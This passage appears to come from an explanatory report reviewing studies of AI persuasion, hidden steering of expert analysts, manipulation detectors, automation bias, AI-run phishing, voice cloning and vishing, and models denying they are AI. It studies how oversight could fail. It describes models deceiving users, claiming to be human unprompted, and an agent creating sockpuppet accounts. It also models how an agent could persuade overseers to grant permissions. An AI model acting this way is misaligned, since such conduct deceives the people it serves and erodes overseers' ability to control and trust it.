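Faisal reports that in one of the Science experiments, 36% to 42% of the 9.4-point average shift remained a month later. Most of the effect fades over longer periods. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the expert trials, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the political positions again, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous with a new £1 bonus than people who had talked to a canvasser.

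Persuasion that fades is a serious weakness in an election campaign, because a voter persuaded in March may have changed back by November. Fading matters much less when the goal is an approval, which takes effect at once, as SoundLogic's release of Tuxedage did.

Fading is also weak evidence about how a system would influence an overseer who works with it every day. Gausen points out that influence can build up with repeated exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect to future research.

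### When a model plays the listener

Trials with thousands of paid participants are slow and expensive, so many developers test influence by having a second model simulate the person. These tests can show that a model produces persuasive or deceptive arguments, and developers can repeat them for every new version, but they can't directly measure whether a person would be persuaded. Gausen notes that an argument's effect depends on the reader, their prior views and the situation, and considers trials with real people the gold standard. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that manipulation succeeds only if a human changes their view, and that a test with simulated users is only as good as the simulation.

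Results from simulated administrators may not carry over to people. A simulated administrator isn't tired, has no job to lose and doesn't dislike being pestered. If the models playing the persuader and the administrator had similar training, they may also find the same arguments convincing, including ones that wouldn't convince a person. The simulation could overstate the danger if the simulated administrator gives way too easily, or understate it if the administrator patiently checks every claim. Successful persuasion in a simulation is therefore a good reason to run a human trial, but we shouldn't be much reassured if it fails.

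### Does laboratory persuasion work in the world?

One weakness of the human trials is that researchers paid people to listen. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts the experimental results but expects them to matter less outside experiments. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and considers it harder to get people's attention or change views they already hold.

Simon cites some cost estimates that fit this view. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that, including the cost of reaching people, winning over one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The model produces text for almost nothing, so the saving would have been far larger if the words had been the expensive part.

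Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that beat champion debaters, so the models' influence should be visible in the world, but finds no evidence of it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI's advantage over professionals probably does not extend outside the lab, and warns that it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

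One reply is that the missing evidence would be hard to find, because a private chat that moves someone's opinion by a few points leaves no public trace, and an election result doesn't show which conversations contributed to it. Another is that AI systems may not need to compete for attention. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that hundreds of millions of people already open a chatbot every week, and some of them ask about politics. There is also little sign so far that people discount an argument because a machine wrote it. But the same researchers concede that it is difficult to hold someone's attention for fourteen minutes outside a paid survey, and that for mass persuasion the number of people reached can matter more than the quality of the argument.

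The rest of the disagreement is about the future. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI's ability to influence people is within the human range today but is reasonably likely to exceed that of the best humans soon, and that this ability would be key to many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. A lack of visible effects in 2026 doesn't refute this forecast, but it is evidence against the view that AI has already surpassed the best humans.

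Sceptics about AI's effect on elections have the better case for now. The trials show how persuasive a model can be with people who are willing to listen, but nobody has shown that campaigns can get large numbers of people to do so.

### Would overseers respond the same way?

Simon's main argument barely applies to overseers, because they can't ignore the system. Ruth, the hospital administrator, reads the agent's message because that is her job, so in this respect she is more like a paid participant than a voter scrolling past an advertisement.

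In other respects, Ruth is better placed to resist persuasion than the participants in the political trials. They were discussing questions with no agreed answer, such as what the government should do, while she had to decide whether three tests had passed. She can check the results, and if she does, how well the agent writes no longer matters. She also knows that an AI system is writing to her and that it is trying to get something from her, whereas the participants knew neither. Finally, she has colleagues, including Tomas, whom she trusts. The AI models were more persuasive than humans who were strangers to the listener, which tells us little about whether an agent could outweigh a warning from him.

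The stakes also differ. Participants had to give an email address to sign a petition, and could give Save the Children at most £1. An administrator can lose her job over a bad approval, which ought to make her more careful. But refusing can also hurt her if it delays a project her manager wants finished, and no participant faced that pressure.

The trials provide only weak evidence on whether knowledge protects people. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is modest, and knowing about a policy is not the same as being professionally trained to spot bad requests. Trials with expert participants and hidden objectives address that question more directly.

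Procedure is probably the largest difference, and these trials can't measure its effect because participants were free to do as they liked. If a system blocks write access until the test log shows a pass, no message can persuade Ruth to grant it early. Where she keeps some discretion, persuasion can still work. Suppose suspicion, training and written rules together removed 95% of the AI's effect on petition signing. One extra approval for every hundred requests would remain, and repeated requests could still add up, as in the calculation for the box games. The 95% is only a guess, because nobody has run the petition experiment on people whose job includes refusing requests.

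## Do people notice when an AI adviser steers them, and does expertise help?

A trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 is more like an overseer's daily work than the petition experiments are. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent without telling them that its opinions depended on coin flips. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption behind most such work, which is that the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

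### Fifty analysts and a coin

The analysts specialised in causal inference, which means working out from data whether one thing caused another. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), all of them had passed a knowledge test, and 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

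Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative. It ran a voluntary advisory service for farmers, and the board had to decide whether to extend the service or close it. The board would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. The analysts worked with Claude Code for roughly an hour and had to make four choices on the way to an estimate:

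- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs;
- whether to compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels after adjusting for other differences between them;
- whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms only or for the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or give large producers more weight.

A competent analyst could defend either option in each pair, but each choice could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. The fifth decision was the recommendation.

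For each decision by each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported a different option.

On the four analytical decisions, the participants went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent completely would still have agreed with it half the time, because the coin would often land on the option they wanted anyway. Suppose that a share *d* of the decisions simply followed the coin and that people made the rest independently. Then

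*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86, so *d* = 0.72.

On this simple model, the coin determined about 72% of the decisions. That matches the main result Herdagdelen and colleagues report, that people chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But KIberblick reports that the agent gave its opinion first on 77% of decisions, so it usually had no stated view to overcome. On 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Much of its influence therefore resembled that of a default setting. An analyst who had written down a preference beforehand would at least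 have noticed when the agent disagreed.

### The recommendation

The agent's view on the fifth decision had a smaller effect. People were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069; a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the agent's view made no difference). With 50 people, the data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large.

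This result is less reassuring than it looks, because by the time the analysts reached the decision that the board would care about most, they had an estimate to compare with a threshold, and the earlier coin flips had helped to produce that estimate. In an analysis that the researchers hadn't preregistered, the agent's four earlier leanings correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% may be too high, since it is an exploratory result from so few people. But it is plausible that an analyst who would have resisted being told what to conclude could still reach that conclusion by accepting four reasonable suggestions about method.

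### Did the analysts notice?

According to KIberblick, none of them suspected that anyone had set the agent's opinions, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% figure is easy to overinterpret. An analyst explaining a choice of statistical method will normally give statistical reasons, and might not mention a human colleague's suggestion either. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along, and we can't tell from the written answers.

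A manager reading the analyst's reasons would have trouble telling how far the agent had shaped the work, because the reasons are sound and in the analyst's own voice. Asking the analyst directly might not help much. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes from the trial that such questions give an incomplete picture of how much influence an AI system had. The analyst's confidence wouldn't show it either, because participants who followed the agent on every decision were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else.

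The trial has several weaknesses as evidence about oversight. It used one task and invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not the field. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started, which left some room to choose analyses that favored their results. This matters little for a 72-point effect, but more for borderline effects. The agent was also instructed to take sides, so the trial doesn't show that agents try to steer people without such instructions.

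An agent without such orders still has preferences. When the researchers gave the task to an agent with no assigned opinions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An analyst who usually follows the agent would usually make those choices too, even though nobody intended to steer them.

Whether the agent manipulated the analysts is debatable. It gave them honest reasons they could inspect, as rational persuasion does, but it hid that it would have argued for the other option if the coin had landed the other way. Both options were defensible, so the analysts had no mistake to catch.

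### When following the agent is sensible

The analysts had good reason to trust the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

Only 11 people worked without AI, so those percentages mean about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but 新智元 reports that those 11 chose to do without AI. People who decline an AI tool may differ in skill, effort or familiarity with modern software, and the comparison can't separate these differences from the agent's effect. Still, a good coding agent probably reduces coding errors at least somewhat.

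An analyst who knows that two methods are equally defensible can reasonably accept the one for which the agent has already written working code, because switching takes time and has no obvious benefit. Most research on overreliance studies whether people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that this approach needs a right answer, which these decisions didn't have.

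Yet deference that makes sense for each analyst can leave an organisation with less oversight than it thinks it has. Suppose that an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of its reports, while an analyst working alone makes one in 20%. She does better by signing whatever the agent produces than by relying on her own work, but her signature then adds nothing and the error rate stays at 5%. If she instead examined the agent's work independently and caught half of its mistakes, the rate would fall to 2.5%, even though she is the worse analyst. A weak checker can still be valuable if her mistakes differ from the agent's, but she loses that value when she adopts its reasoning.

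The loss grows when many people use the same model. If ten teams reach the same conclusion, their agreement is normally strong evidence for it, but if all ten took the agent's preferred options, it is worth little more than one analysis. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, which could also make reviews of AI safety less independent. One example would be an agent that helps to assess its own successor.

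### Advisers with a worse option to sell

Following the agent did no apparent harm to the fictional cooperative. But in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave advisers a goal that was bad for the user. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a revised version of the paper in September 2026.

In the trial, 233 participants each worked through three hypothetical problems. Some chose purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others dealt with emotional difficulties, such as a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. The worse purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser, and rated them again.

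Participants were randomly assigned to one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a set of established influence tactics. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers with the hidden aim were scored 100 points if the user chose the target option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one.

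On emotional problems, participants switched to a worse option in about 42% of cases with either steering adviser and in 13% with the neutral one. On purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with the steering advisers. The 2025 version gives two different figures for the neutral adviser on purchases, 28% and 36%. Participants also switched to the best purchase less often with the steering advisers, in about 5% of cases compared with 32% with the neutral one.

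Nonalgorithmic reports that in the *PNAS* version the shift was as large as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems, and the odds of preferring a worse option were 5 to 8 times higher. A fivefold increase in odds is a less than fivefold increase in probability. If 20% of people would prefer the worse option anyway, the odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by five gives 5 to 4, or a probability of about 56%.

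Most participants were happy with the advice, as these figures from the 2025 version show. The first number in each cell is for purchases and the second is for emotional problems.

| Adviser | Called it helpful | Mentioned a possible ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% / 87.1% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% / 86.4% | 13.2% / 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% / 75.6% | 28.9% / 9.7% |

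The researchers didn't ask about motives, so more people may have had suspicions than wrote them down. Even so, a user's satisfaction is very weak evidence of whose interests an adviser is serving. An organisation that judged agents by how helpful its staff found them would probably have approved all three.

Adding tactics didn't reliably increase the adviser's influence, which fits what Akbulut and colleagues found at Google DeepMind, where more frequent manipulation wasn't reliably more successful. A simple instruction to prefer the wrong option was enough to influence people, and an adviser can follow it by praising one product and saying little about another. On purchases, the added tactics seem to have made people more suspicious, but the difference was between about 11 and 5 people out of 38, so it could be chance.

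These participants chose among imaginary products with no money at stake. Their only information came from the adviser, which is true of some overseers but not all.

### Can software detect the steering?

If people miss the steering, another AI system could read the conversation and raise an alarm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such detectors track actual changes in people's beliefs.

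The study had 1,035 participants in the US and the UK. Each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated the statement again. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as pushing risky investments) or benign. In some it had personal details about the participant.

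The researchers then tested the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The results did not correlate with how much participants' beliefs changed.

A detector that correctly spots a manipulative tactic can still be useful, because an overseer would want to know about the attempt even if it failed. But an organisation can't use the scores to decide which approvals to reopen. The test was also hard because it counted movement in either direction, so a participant who saw through the sales pitch and became more sceptical would count as strongly influenced.

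Shen and colleagues also had language models directly predict each person's change of belief. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, which means they could account for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it. Predictions of this quality might help select conversations for a person to review, but they would miss many that mattered.

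### Automation bias, and its opposite

Automation bias can lead an overseer to stop checking an AI system's work and accept its mistakes, even when those mistakes aren't attempts to steer the overseer. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an experiment from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI system's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. When the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7% of the mistakes, while people with an AI assistant caught 20.6%.

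Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% alone, 61.7% with one assistant and 64.5% with another, because people did better with help when the AI was right, which offset their losses when it was wrong. A company that measured only average accuracy would see no problem. But an overseer's job is to stop the bad cases, so gains on the others don't make up for missing them.

An experiment with radiologists suggests that professionals should not simply trust AI systems less. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) reports that the AI tool performed better than two-thirds of the participating radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists had no way to tell good predictions from bad ones case by case, so they didn't know when to defer, and they frequently overruled the tool when its confidence was high. This is the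 opposite of automation bias, and a general warning against trusting machines would have made it worse.

An overseer can also admit that she doesn't know, and this is often the right choice because she can withhold approval until she learns more. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions for which they had ensured the AI advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Those with AI available almost never declined, and they were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones restored only some of their caution. An administrator given a plausible explanation may have the same trouble saying that she doesn't understand a request.

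### Does expertise help?

IT之家 reports that in the Anthropic trial, experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent influenced participants. Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and all of them were specialists of some kind, so the trial only compares experts with other experts.

Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found more encouraging signs. They had 20 professionals with different levels of data science skill work on a real company's hiring assessment with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who handed most of the work to the agent got further, but their answers were invalid more often. Experts tended to break the problem into parts and examine the agent's output, but finished less. This study is even smaller, but an expert can find flaws in a bad solution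 to a hiring test, whereas the agent's advice about farm productivity gave experts nothing comparable to find.

That difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Knowing a subject helps people recognise a mistake more than it helps them notice that they have accepted one reasonable option without considering another. Knowing about AI may not make up for this. An essay in The Transmitter describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission questions. Those who understood AI better were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

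Expertise can also be hard to use. The experts who checked the agent's work completed fewer tasks, and managers who count completed tasks will notice the lower output before they notice the errors those experts prevented.

### Reviewing what the agent selects

The analysts in the Anthropic trial had access to the data, the code and the agent, but many reviewers have only a finished report. Suppose a company will release a new model if it fails fewer than 5% of its safety tests, and an agent runs the tests and writes up the result. The agent must decide which tests are valid, how to score a partial failure, whether to give serious failures more weight and how to combine repeated runs. With two defensible options for each decision, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to calculate the failure rate. These might give results from 2% to 9%, and the report might include only the 4% result.

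The reviewer could check every number in that report and find no mistake. Verifying a random sample of claims is a good defence against false statements, but it would also turn up nothing. Even if she were an excellent statistician, she might approve the method, because it is sound. She would need to know about the other fifteen results, and a well-written report would give her no reason to ask about them.

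A second reviewer with the same report is in the same position, so an extra signature adds less protection than it did when Ruth could call Tomas, who had information that hadn't come from the agent. If the second reviewer instead had the raw test results and chose a method before seeing the agent's, the two reviewers might disagree, and the 4% would look like one of several possible answers.

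## What can AI systems do by email, by telephone and under false identities?

The analysts in the Anthropic trial knew they were working with an AI system but didn't know about its instructions. A fraudster hides more, including who is writing or calling. Most of the evidence on AI systems in this role comes from research on crime, where a person picks the victims and the goal, and the AI system does some or all of the writing or talking.

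### Email

Phishing emails imitate legitimate ones to get the reader to open a link, reveal a password or pay a bill. Spear phishing tailors the email using facts about the recipient. This used to take a lot of work because somebody had to look each person up.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether an AI system could research, write and send phishing emails tailored to each recipient. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who gave their affiliation and field and expected to receive targeted marketing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. The first group got an ordinary phishing email adapted from real spam, and 12% clicked on its link. The second got an email written by human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an automated tool searched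 the web for each person, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write an individual message and sent it, and 54% clicked. For the fourth, a person could correct the tool's work, and 56% clicked.

The AI and the experts tied, but each group had about 25 people, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering research jobs in any discipline, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. The 12% is the click rate for one reworked spam email, and a competent human fraudster may do far better. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so despite its date it is not evidence about recent models.

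A much larger trial found lower rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,700 people at a university, as part of its phishing awareness training. Their system started from nothing but each person's email address. The training company Phishing Tackle gives the results for each kind of email:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
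| Tailored automatically by AI | 10.0% |
| Tailored by hand, for 100 recipients | 24.2% |

Having an AI write the email made no real difference unless the AI also tailored the message, and people still tailored it better. With 100 recipients, the 24.2% could be off by about eight points either way, which isn't enough to close the gap. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 tie, because the experts in that trial hadn't tailored their email to individuals.

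Other evidence favours the AI. The training company Hoxhunt has compared AI-written spear phishing with the work of its own human specialists since 2023. According to SecurityWeek, the AI got 31% fewer clicks than the humans in 2023 and 24% more by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells protection against phishing, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, but it also reported the AI's weaker result in 2023. It is still unclear whether the best AI-written emails now outperform the best human ones.

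Fraudsters often target older people. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, which works out to only 4.5% of the emails. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether ordinary phishing would have worked as well. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

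### What a click proves

People who click a link won't necessarily type a password into the page it opens or send anyone money, and an intruder usually needs them to do one of those. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which reviews earlier field trials, describes a stricter test than measuring clicks, in which researchers counted how many of 2,624 students submitted their login details to a fake university portal.

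A missing click is also hard to interpret. Only 60 of the 101 people in the 2024 trial clicked or claimed their gift card or donation within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

We also can't compare click rates from different trials to see whether AI is improving, because the rates depend so much on the subject of the message. In another experiment from the same review, 7,225 undergraduates received imitation phishing emails in eight versions. The average click rate was 13.3%, but a threat about course registration got 37.3%. The ratio between those rates is bigger than the ratio between the rates for AI-tailored and generic emails in the 2026 university trial. A fall from 54% in one trial to 10% in another is therefore very weak evidence about the models.

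Some recent studies don't measure clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports what survey respondents said they would hypothetically do with an email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses ratings of how suspicious the emails looked, because sending them to real targets raises ethical problems. Such ratings can show that a message looks plausible, but people rating an email for a survey examine it more closely than a busy person with many unread messages usually would.

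### The telephone

Software can clone a voice from recordings of the speaker. To fool a listener, the clone has to sound both human and like that particular speaker.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) describe two studies in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. In one, people heard single clips, half of them AI-generated, and judged whether each was real. According to a later paper, *RealityTest* (2026), they recognised AI speech only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In the other study, people heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were clones.

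Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, studied that question about identity on a larger scale, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. When listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same speaker, they judged the two to be the same person in 59% of responses. Listeners also made mistakes about real recordings, though less often.

Listeners in these tests could compare two recordings directly, which makes a clone easier to detect than on a phone call, where they would have to rely on memory. But most listeners presumably know a politician's voice less well than their manager's, so they may miss differences they would notice in a call from their manager. A caller in a real attack can also explain a slightly odd voice, for example by claiming to be a manager on a bad line at the airport.

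In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could also manage the conversation. A person gave the system the phone number, the victim's name, the character to play and the information to get, and it then conducted the call by itself. It used ready-made voices rather than cloned ones. The 240 participants played employees of a fictitious company who had access to sensitive information, and 52% of them disclosed some of it.

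Warnings helped a lot. Of the participants who had heard nothing about the risk, 77% disclosed sensitive information, compared with 33% of those with the strongest warning. But the economics are less comforting. The researchers put the cost of each success at $0.50 to $1.16, depending on how aware the victims were. If those figures belong to the least and most warned groups, a single call cost about the same in both:

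$0.50 × 0.77 ≈ $1.16 × 0.33 ≈ $0.38.

The strongest warning prevented more than half of the disclosures, yet it would cost a criminal only 66 cents more per success.

The participants were giving away invented secrets in a paid study, and some may have thought that cooperating with the caller was part of the job. Real employees have more to lose. The experiment shows that a 2024 model could hold a purposeful phone conversation that 68% of participants found realistic, but it is weaker evidence about how many employees would give away real secrets.

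Real frauds have relied more on people. In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but was reassured by a video call with the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had made the footage in advance from existing videos, which would mean that people directed the whole fraud and AI supplied the faces and voices.

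The employee had looked for confirmation but got it from a call that the criminals had arranged. Calling the officer back on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud.

### Posing as a person

An AI system can mislead people about its identity without impersonating a particular person, since people may assume that it is human. *RealityTest*, from the AI Security Institute, examines what happens when people start to wonder whether they are talking to an AI. The researchers first gave 784 people in 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about whether the other party was an AI. In other replies, people asked personal questions, such as whether the other party was married, or suggested a video call. People were less direct in the dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a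 human match.

The researchers then asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions while each played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent. Text models said they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and speech models in 10% to 57%. When the researchers told the best performers never to say they were AI, the rates dropped to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90%, when it had no role to play, to below 5%.

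These rates count both lies and evasive answers as failures to disclose. They still show that asking a system whether it is an AI is a poor test. We can generally believe a "yes", but a "no" is very weak evidence, because one sentence from whoever set up the system can produce it. The wording of the question also accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model did, so someone who gets a vague reply might get a straight answer by asking differently.

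In those tests, a person wrote the instruction to conceal. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne found that eight flagship models all hid that they were AI when told to, and that seven claimed to be human without instruction when the task rewarded it. The second finding is more worrying for oversight, because a job that was easier to finish as a human was enough to make the models lie.

A conversation can also give the AI system information, under either kind of identity. The AI Security Institute reports that models can infer what a person is concealing. An administrator who refuses to hand over a password may therefore still reveal something useful, such as which colleague has it. Gausen has also reported that AI systems beat humans at deception.

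Criminals and governments have used false identities to get jobs. The institute's review mentions state-linked actors who used AI to create such identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. One victim was KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff to resist social engineering. It disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean operative using a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4's security software issued an alert when the new employee's company laptop began loading malware.

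AI contributed less here than the headlines suggest. It improved a photograph, but a real person sat through the interviews. The nearest example of an agent creating a whole identity and running it alone is the AI Security Institute's incident, in which the agent set up what Semafor calls sockpuppet accounts.

### What AI changes for a fraudster

The clearest change is the price. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the automated tool's work by hand for four targets and took about 34 minutes per target, including 23 minutes of research. At $20 an hour, that is about $11 an email, compared with roughly four cents for the tool.

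Combining those costs with the click rates from the 2026 university trial gives a rough comparison:

- by hand, $11.33 ÷ 0.242 ≈ $47 per click;
- automatically, $0.04 ÷ 0.10 = $0.40 per click.

The figures come from different trials, and four cents excludes the cost of building the tool. But the gap is so large that the conclusion should hold even if the figures are considerably off. A criminal could use emails less than half as effective as a skilled human's and still pay about a hundredth as much per click.

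There is less reason to expect AI-written emails to be uniquely persuasive. Much of AI's lead over human experts in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues seems to have depended on speed, and the recipient of an email doesn't see how quickly the sender wrote it.

Figueiredo and colleagues note that phone calls have had a higher success rate than phishing emails, but each call needed a human fraudster for as long as it lasted. The AI system needs no human on the line and can hold many calls at the same time. At 38 cents a call, $1,000 pays for about 2,600 calls.

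Heiding and Lermen argue, more speculatively, that models can adapt a fraud to other languages and cultures, and can build trust with a victim over days or weeks. This is plausible, since models are fluent in many languages and don't tire of long exchanges, but Heiding and Lermen's trial tested neither claim because it used only single emails in English. A longer fraud also gives the victim more time to mention the contact to a sceptical relative.

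For now, AI often speeds up human fraudsters instead of replacing them. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists who documented people held in Southeast Asian scam factories and forced to use language models on their victims. We can't tell from fraud statistics how much difference the models make. US reports of high-loss impersonation scams against older people more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, but that period began before ChatGPT existed, and the total doesn't distinguish frauds that used AI from those that didn't.

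### What still stops most attempts

Spam filters block many phishing emails before anyone reads them. When Heiding and colleagues tested real spam for their control group, filters kept blocking it, and they had to rewrite the message until it got through. These filters look for text and links that people have reported before, so they work less well when every email is new.

AI can also help filter out phishing emails. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. An office that receives thousands of emails a day would soon switch off a filter that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate ones, but such a filter would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18 (0.9^18 ≈ 0.15).

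Even if the email arrives, the recipient may not click. More than half of the recipients in the 2024 trial clicked on an AI-tailored email, but in the much larger 2026 trial 10% did. Suspicious participants in the 2024 trial most often mentioned the sender. A criminal can't easily send from a genuine address, which is the weakness that sender authentication exploits. But an intruder may need only one victim. If 20 administrators each have an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 88%.

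Other barriers can prevent or limit harm after the deception has worked. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. KnowBe4's interviewers were fooled, but the laptop's security software limited the damage.

### From criminals to an agent's overseers

An agent that tried to mislead its own overseers would have little use for the criminal's main advantage, which is volume. Someone who sends 7,700 emails loses almost nothing when 90% of the recipients ignore them. The hospital's agent has Ruth, Tomas and perhaps a few others to write to, and any of them can report it. Suppose that each message has a 10% chance of success and that, as in the calculation for the box games, one refusal in five leads to a shutdown. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance that it succeeds before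 that happens is

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36.

A criminal with the same success rate and no fear of being reported would eventually succeed almost every time.

In the experiments, people also supplied the AI systems with phone lines, sending addresses, targets and a goal. To ring Ruth in Tomas's voice, the agent would have to find recordings of him, open accounts with a voice service and a phone service, and pay for them. Any of these steps could fail or appear in the logs. But the logs are useful only if somebody reads them in time, and Ruth could grant a permission within a minute of the call.

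She also knows how the agent normally behaves. If it always attaches the test results and today it doesn't, she has a warning that someone reading a stranger's email would not get. As long as the agent writes under its own name, the research on hidden AI identity hardly applies, because she already knows it is an AI.

But familiarity also helps the agent. The automated tool in the 2024 trial searched the web for information about each target and identified the wrong person in 4% of cases. An agent in the team's chat may have read months of messages, and could know how Tomas writes, which deadline worries Ruth and who approves what. Its requests come from a genuine internal address, which removes the most common reason for suspicion, and sender authentication would correctly confirm that the message came from the agent.

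A successful request also does more harm than a click on a phishing link, because the agent has the permission as soon as Ruth clicks "approve". After a phishing click, a bank or a second password can still prevent the loss.

For these reasons, the click rates, such as the 10% of university staff who opened a link, are a poor guide to how often an agent's false requests would succeed. The telephone experiment is a closer match because its participants played employees with information to protect, and some had been explicitly warned. It suggests that a warning will substantially reduce disclosures, but that many will still occur.

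The evidence from crime applies most directly to outsiders such as the support worker at the database company, who knows none of what Ruth knows about the agent. If he refuses, the agent can try another company, and each new stranger will know as little as he did.

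## Have AI systems tried to manipulate people without being told to?

The AI systems in the fraud experiments had orders to deceive people, but others have done so without being told to.

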